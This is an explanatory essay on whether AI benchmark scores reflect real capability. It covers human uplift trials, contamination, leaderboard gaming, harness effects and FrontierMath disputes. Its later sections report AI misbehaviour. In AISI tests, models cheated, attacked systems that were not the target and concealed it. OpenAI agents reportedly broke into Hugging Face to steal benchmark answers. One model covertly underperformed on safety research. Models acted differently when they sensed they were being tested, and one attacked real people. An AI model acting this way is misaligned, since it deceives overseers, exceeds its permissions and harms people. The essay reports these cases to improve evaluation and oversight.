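Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fairly well by itself on METR's benchmark, where its 50% time horizon was an hour. But for that benchmark METR timed people who were new to the code, while the developers in this trial knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Screen recordings show that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching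 for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking. They were free to work without AI, so the slowdown also means that they often used it when working without it would have been faster. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including overconfidence in the tool.

METR found a similar slowdown among the 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the objection that the programmers were slower because they were new to the tools. A much stronger objection is that the tools have since improved. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models became strikingly more capable within months, and that a slowdown had become much harder to believe.

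### The trial that programmers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

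The returning programmers' interval barely overlaps with the one from the first trial, which suggests something had changed. The size of the change is much harder to establish because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

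In a hypothetical case, a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 70% on the other five, so the true average saving is 40%. If the programmer submits only the first five, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the tasks left out.

Some programmers also submitted tasks but didn't finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. This weakens the comparison even among the submitted tasks, because if the slowest tasks go unfinished in the group without AI, that group's average time looks too short. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

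METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the refusals worse. It thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, and based on its interviews, it believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That is reasonable, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem, since the participant who wrote about it also admitted to holding back important or daunting tasks.

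METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Randomly choosing which programmers use AI for everything would stop them holding back tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

### A task on which AI halved the time

A newer trial did find a large gain. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied the task of rerunning a scientific paper's code to check whether it produces the published result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 97% on a benchmark of 39 such tasks. The researchers then had five people try to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half with a GPT-5.4 agent and half without AI. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because five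 of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with the agent did.

In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work after the person started it. This helps explain why the high score carried over, since the less a person has to do, the closer the joint result gets to the model's own. The job also came with clear instructions and a published number to compare the answer with, while METR's programmers had to write code that fitted an old project's unwritten conventions.

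The five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent. The researchers also had no independent check that a reproduction was correct, so they measured speed but not accuracy. Still, these problems would have to be severe to produce a twofold difference by themselves.

The answer also depends on whether researchers test people only while they use the model or also afterwards. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, and when they had to extend it without the agent, they did little better than the others.

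Faster coding doesn't always produce a matching increase in finished software either. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive* reports that in data on over 100,000 developers, agents that work alongside the programmer raised the number of proposed code changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap across 718 firms and traced it to code review, which took longer and sent more changes back after firms adopted agents. Neither study randomised who used AI, but the code review explanation fits the maintainers' rejection of so many patches that passed the automatic tests, because reviewers have to find the faults those tests miss.

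### The public and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the same models on the same problems, both alone and with members of the public using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. The Oxford researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each of them GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. People without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

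When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The people without a chatbot chose the right response about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13).

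The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss happened because users didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The second loss happened after the model gave a good answer. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 66% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of its users' final answers contained one. Even if all of those users got the condition from the model, only about half of the people who saw a correct suggestion used it.

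The models were partly responsible for this. They suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so people without medical training had to judge which suggestions were good. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested whether two methods that don't use real people could find such failures. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded, and the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. The researchers also replaced the users with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people,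 and their results showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found hard. ImpactBench and *VERA-MH* also use simulated conversations, and agreement between their automatic judges and experts doesn't show that real users would have had the same conversations.

The trial ran in late 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users will do better too. In the trial, the models working alone already named relevant conditions 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would probably help little with that task. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main conclusion harder to miss. Current models may well do both, but we can't confirm that from an exam score.

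Medical training doesn't reliably close the gap either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The trial also differs from real use because participants earned £2.25 for reading about symptoms they didn't have. Someone in actual pain might describe it more fully and take the advice more seriously, or fear might make them worse at both. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute numbers, since everyone worked from the same invented scenarios.

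### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, developers have used tests to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous. By early 2025, models were beating experts on many of these tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by someone who worked on a trial of how far such scores carry over to laboratory work.

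Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of practical tasks. Chance decided whether they had the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks:

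| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The trial had only nine successes in total, so it couldn't have reliably detected a moderate effect. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large relative loss and a large relative gain. The approximate interval for the absolute difference, from 10 points lower to 7 points higher with AI, is more informative. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, and a 15-point gain is well outside that interval.

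There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, and an analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. But the interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

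Results are very different when people answer the benchmark questions themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked through questions and computer exercises from eight biology benchmarks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for those with AI. So novices can get useful answers from a chatbot, at least for computer-based tasks. The laboratory study also required practical skill, and participants in both of its groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A fourfold gain on written tests is therefore a poor guide to the gain in laboratory work.

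Hong and colleagues don't present their result as a worst case, noting that newer and more specialised tools already existed when they published and that people will get better at using them. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could analyse them. But people who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more practice may not be enough.

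Researchers disagree about whether trials like this should aim for a statistical verdict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that they should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, since regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead asks for a threshold of p < 0.005 before anyone claims a new effect. Description can explain a result, as the Oxford transcripts did. But a developer with a written capability threshold has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and ten careful case histories aren't enough evidence for that decision.

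### Trials take longer than models last

The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and a team of four spent more than a year setting it up and running it. But companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, according to METR. Four frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could start using GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result describes a changing mixture of models. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend fixing one version at the start. This avoids the problem, but many users have stopped using that model by the time the trial ends.

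Publication adds to the delay. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but the results of both were published in February 2026.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model at little cost, but models now beat the experts on most biology benchmarks within months.

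The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the uplift they measure to validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. Two trials a year would provide only two points for comparing benchmark scores with uplift, each with a wide interval, and the next model could still depart from the pattern. The plan also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer can do this when people use the model through its own servers, but not when it has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

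## Why do internal scores drift away from real capability?

Trials with real people are slow, so a developer usually has to assume that a test score still means what it did when someone last compared it with an outside result. That assumption can fail for several reasons, which require different checks depending on whether they make scores too high or too low.

### Test items in the training data

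Contamination happens, even without any dishonesty, when test questions or their solutions end up in the data a model learns from. The model can then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out, which inflates its score. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues call contamination "basically inevitable" because training datasets are too large to clean thoroughly. They add that building new benchmarks out of old datasets raises the risk.

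Suppose 10% of a test's items have leaked, and a model recalls all of those and solves 60% of the rest. It scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64%, which is 4 points higher than it would score without the leak. Developers can check for this by testing the model on new items of the same difficulty, but small tests can miss the drop. With 500 old items and 200 new ones, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a real 4-point drop would look like chance. Each set would need nearly 1,200 items for the drop to reach two standard errors.

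An easier check is to alter the old items. Bean and colleagues suggest adding digits to the numbers in a maths problem or swapping out irrelevant context, changes that barely affect how people perform. Comparing each altered item with its original mostly cancels out differences in difficulty between items. A lower score on the altered versions suggests memorisation, although a model that is merely sensitive to wording would also score lower.

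### Optimising towards the test

A private test is less likely to leak, but a developer can still inflate its scores without training on any of the test items. If the developer repeatedly chooses training data that raises the score, its choices will gradually favour whatever earns points on the test, including things unrelated to the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this effect for the voting leaderboard Chatbot Arena. They trained versions of a model on a fixed budget and varied how much of the training data came from the arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Gulliksen's check for coached pupils is meant to detect this pattern, in which test marks rise but schoolwork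 doesn't improve.

Companies also had unequal access to the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of it, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the argument about fairness. The training experiment is easier to trust because other researchers could repeat it.

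A developer can detect this problem by keeping a second test of the same ability that nobody consults when making training decisions. If the main score rises 10 points and the reserved one rises 3, most of the gain is probably specific to the main test. The reserved test loses its value once people start acting on its results.

### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer can also get an inflated score by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result. Suppose it has ten variants, and each would answer exactly 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 600 questions, each score has a standard error of 2 points, so some variants will score 58% and others 62% by luck. The average of the highest score is:

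expected best score = 60 + 2 × 1.54 = 63.1%

The 1.54 is the average value of the largest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% |
| 27 | 64.0% |
| 100 | 65.0% |

The developer can check for this inflation by retesting the winner on 600 new questions, where its score will average 60% again. The inflation is smaller when all the variants answer the same questions, because an easy set raises all their scores and so doesn't help any one of them win.

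Real variants also differ in ability. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of ten would average 64.4% on the test but have an average true score of 62.2%. Choosing it would be a good decision, since its true score would average 2.2 points more than that of a variant picked at random, but reporting 64.4% as its ability would be a mistake. The same overestimate can occur when a company's staff choose between saved checkpoints, prompts or harness settings.

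Chatbot Arena let some companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they chose. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They couldn't see those variants' scores to work out how much either company gained, so they tried the method themselves with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, but a company free to publish only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

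Meta also promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the leaderboard score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different model to the public. Even a perfectly accurate score for the experimental version would have been weak evidence about the released one. Readers of a published score therefore need to know how many variants the developer tested and whether the one with the score is the one it released. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

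### A public ranking and a hidden one

The effects of selection and optimisation should both show up when systems face tasks their builders haven't seen. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by IBM researchers, proposes ranking AI agents by predictive validity, which it defines narrowly as how well a ranking on known tasks matches the ranking on new ones. Its most striking evidence comes from a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, which 149 teams entered. In the part about carrying out plans, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was −0.13, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other.

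The correlation is weaker evidence than the figure of 149 teams makes it sound, because it covers only 13 entries (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). Each entry faced 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones, and the 13 entries had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from 73% on the public scenarios to 45% on the hidden ones, a difference of three scenarios.

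With so little data, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The competition is therefore evidence against strong agreement between the two rankings, but its results are also consistent with a moderate positive correlation. A score on 11 scenarios can have a standard error of about 15 points. If the entries' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, that noise would limit the expected correlation to roughly 0.3, even if the public and hidden scenarios tested the same skill. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* therefore treats the result as only suggestive.

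The planning part of the competition, with 20 entries, gives better evidence. The ranking held up fairly well between the public and hidden scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the average score fell from 54% to 43%. Selection probably contributed to the drop, because the organisers used each team's best public submission. The hidden scenarios also involved unfamiliar types of equipment, so they may have been harder.

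Every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition compared prompts and harnesses and can't show whether public rankings of models are reliable. The hidden scenarios were also only a test, and nobody measured how the agents would perform in a factory.

### Models that exploit the grader

A model can also raise its score by passing a test without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its cyberattack tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each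 and that all five cheated in some runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #178* that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal a benchmark's answers.

Successful cheating makes a score too high, but correcting for it can make the score too low. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 63% if those 20 runs are dropped. The model might have solved some of the 20 honestly if it had tried, so its real ability is somewhere between 50% and 70%. The developer should say which rule it used.

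Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs and has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It considers its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods affect cheating more than ability does.

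An impossible task can be another check, since any pass must be illegitimate. AISI once created one by mistake. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Even when a test is sound and a model passes it without cheating, the score can mislead if the test covers only the parts of a job that software can grade. Models tend to do better on those parts, so the score is too high as a measure of the whole job. Developers can also train models on automatically graded tasks, which would widen the gap between performance on those parts and on the whole job over time.

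In a hypothetical job, a program can check the answers for 40% of the work. A model succeeds on 80% of that work and 30% of the rest, so it scores 80% on a test that covers only the checkable work and completes 50% of the whole job. Its successor succeeds on 95% and 35%. The test score rises by 15 points, but the share of the job completed rises by only 9 points, to 59%.

Adding more test items of the same kind won't reveal this error. The developer needs to list what the job involves, whether or not it is easy to grade, and have experts judge a sample of what the test leaves out. METR's maintainers did essentially this for code quality.

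### Saturation

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Their scores may be accurate as percentages, but they understate progress because they have little room left to rise. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and the next answers 99%, the newer model makes a third as many mistakes. But on a test of 100 questions, that 2-point gap could easily be luck.

The highest score a test allows in practice can be well below 100%, for instance because some items are faulty. On the planning leaderboard in the IBM-led competition, four teams tied for the top score of 73%, and the 20 teams had only eight different scores. Bunched scores are the usual warning sign of saturation, and a harder test that still separates the same systems confirms it. A saturated test is useful mainly for spotting models that have got worse.

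### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes the score too low, sometimes by a large margin. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a study in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered questions about industrial equipment. The model earned 50% to 68% of the marks with a tool that searched the reference material once, and about 90% with one that let it search repeatedly and follow up what it found. The second tool used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The study had only ten scenarios, so the exact gain is uncertain. In another industrial system, tighter prompting raised agreement with a set of fixed rules from 0.68 to 0.91 without a change of model.

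Token budgets have a similar effect in cybersecurity. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated how fast their abilities were growing. AISI acknowledges that this limit makes models look weaker than they are. It has used up to 100 million tokens in experiments and says recent models benefit most from larger budgets.

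Whether a low-budget score is an error depends on what the score is used to claim. A customer who will spend a dollar per task wants to know what the model can do for a dollar. A developer checking a danger threshold needs to know what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model. To find out, testers can keep raising the budget and improving the tools until the score levels off. If the score is still rising at the largest budget they can afford, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

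Uneven elicitation can distort a trend too. If a company builds a careful harness for its new model and compares the result with an old model's score from a worse harness, some of the apparent progress comes from the harness.

A model may also put less effort into some tasks for reasons that a bigger budget won't fix. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities description, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and suggested that the model treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the cause, testing only the safety version would have underestimated the model's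 coding ability. One way to detect this is to vary the description while keeping the work the same.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Newer models tend to show more of it. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra.

Reading a model's reasoning can miss much of its awareness that it is being tested. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that rates of stated awareness may be unreliable.

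*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. It measured their accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. These scores show how well a model can tell the difference when asked, but not how often it thinks about it unprompted.

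Awareness of being tested weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. Recognising that a hard maths problem comes from a benchmark doesn't help a model find the proof, and the model was presumably trying to answer correctly anyway. In a behaviour test, the model is able to respect a warning or ignore it, for example, and the tester wants to know which it will do in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may choose differently, in which case the tester learns only how it behaves in tests.

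OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found a similar divide in how often the company's o3 model mentioned being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over part of its training, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on ability tests. However, o3 also began to reason more about graders and oversight in general, and it did so on both kinds of test. A model that thinks about the grader may find a way to cheat it or deliberately underperform. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs that a model recognized it was being tested on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

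The effect on behaviour can go in either direction. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test (reported by Tangermann in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These figures are tentative because they come from one artificial task in an experiment that took a couple of days.

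In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern. All six models they studied responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in similar situations from real use. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

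The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, telling models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered their success rates. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the prompt experiment doesn't depend on that match.

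OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still of some use for comparing models. The absolute scores were wrong, though, and in an unexpected direction. A model's belief that nothing is real can also accompany much worse conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test and reasoned that they were simulated.

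Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but OpenAI notes that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. They can also measure the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested, by changing what it believes about the test or by comparing the results with real use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 falls short in measuring this effect. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found almost nothing in the card on whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

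## Do outside testers get the same results?

A developer can easily miss faults in its own tests, and outsiders have no particular reason to trust the scores it reports. The most direct check is to have someone else run the same test on the same model. Epoch AI does this for a range of public benchmarks, documenting its settings and keeping them consistent across models.

If outside testers get the same score, the developer's number probably didn't come from a scoring mistake or an undisclosed advantage. Rerunning a test can also expose selective reporting. If a developer ran a test several times and published only the highest score, the average of several outside runs will probably be lower. Outsiders who test every model on the same benchmarks can also publish the scores that a developer left out of its launch table.

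But a rerun uses the same questions, so it can't show that the test measures anything useful. One example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may not have affected scores, but before the update, two careful testers could have got the same score for a model and both been wrong about how much mathematics it could do.

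### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester also involved FrontierMath. When OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024, research chief Mark Chen said it had scored over 25% in internal tests "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power while answering. No other model had scored more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on Epoch's own test, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

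Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points, which is about four times its standard error. But the two tests differed in at least four ways:

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version from before the release | Released version, tuned for use in products |
| Computing budget | "Aggressive" | Smaller |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Questions | Probably an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |
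| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

The change of questions can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set kept all 180 and the model solved none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch's result works out to about 29 correct answers, so even on this extreme assumption, a shortfall of about 16 remains unexplained.

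There is direct evidence that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, had tested o3 before its release. It said the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee also said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use.

The computing budget probably mattered a great deal too. OpenAI's December chart included a lower figure for o3 alongside the headline one, and BusinessGhana notes that the lower figure matched Epoch's result. The two organisations therefore agreed fairly well about o3 under more ordinary conditions, but OpenAI emphasised the higher score.

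Nobody has published a test that changes one of the four factors at a time, so we can't say how many points each contributed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the harness, the computing budget and the question set as possible reasons for such differences, without choosing between them. In Epoch's harness, for example, a model can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each on ordinary hardware. A company that allows more time or faster hardware could let its model search for an answer by brute force.

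A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how OpenAI reported a score of 32% while Epoch found 11%. OpenAI's figure was for o3-mini with a Python tool, but Epoch's harness also provides one. Access to a tool therefore can't fully explain the gap, though the way a harness prompts the model to use it might.

Chen's statement was accurate as far as anyone can tell, since he said the result was internal and used a lot of computing. But a customer who read "25%" and bought access to o3 got a model that scored 10%, so Epoch's number is clearly the better one for customers. OpenAI's number was more relevant to what the company's technology could do at the end of 2024 regardless of cost, but no outsider could check it on FrontierMath without the December version.

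### Who has seen the answers

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI can see the solutions to 250 of them but receives only the questions for the other 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about this arrangement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the material, and that Epoch's lead mathematician couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until Epoch had tested the model on the 50 problems with withheld solutions.

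An ordinary rerun would miss this, because a model that had memorised the solutions would score just as well when Epoch tested it. A better check is to compare the model's scores on the 250 exposed problems with its scores on the other 50, but 50 is so few that an unfair advantage of 10 points could be mistaken for chance.

There is no sign that OpenAI broke its promise. Memorisation would also be a poor explanation for the o3 gap, because the released model would presumably have memorised the same answers.

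### Changing only the harness

A test in September 2026 came much closer to isolating a single cause. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The 37-point difference is more than twice the gap for o3, and the same organisation reported both results.

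The article's title goes too far, because Astra still scored 62.7% without OpenAI's harness. Running other companies' models in that harness would be one way to separate its effect from Astra's own ability. If their scores also rose to nearly 100%, most of the gain would come from the harness. If only Astra improved, the harness would be bringing out an ability that the other models lack.

Which figure to quote depends on the purpose. A shared harness gives a cleaner comparison between models, although it may suit some better than others. A test of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability should use the best harness available, since an attacker would. The developer's and outside tester's figures can also differ because the outside tester needs to correct something, as ARC Prize did when it revised five of its metrics after Astra's launch.

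Testers who have only public access can't always control these conditions. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its staff had to enter the questions by hand on the ChatGPT website because of problems with OpenAI's programming interface. The model solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. This result is good evidence about the product subscribers use, but it is less useful for a strict comparison with models that Epoch tested through its usual software, because the website has its own harness.

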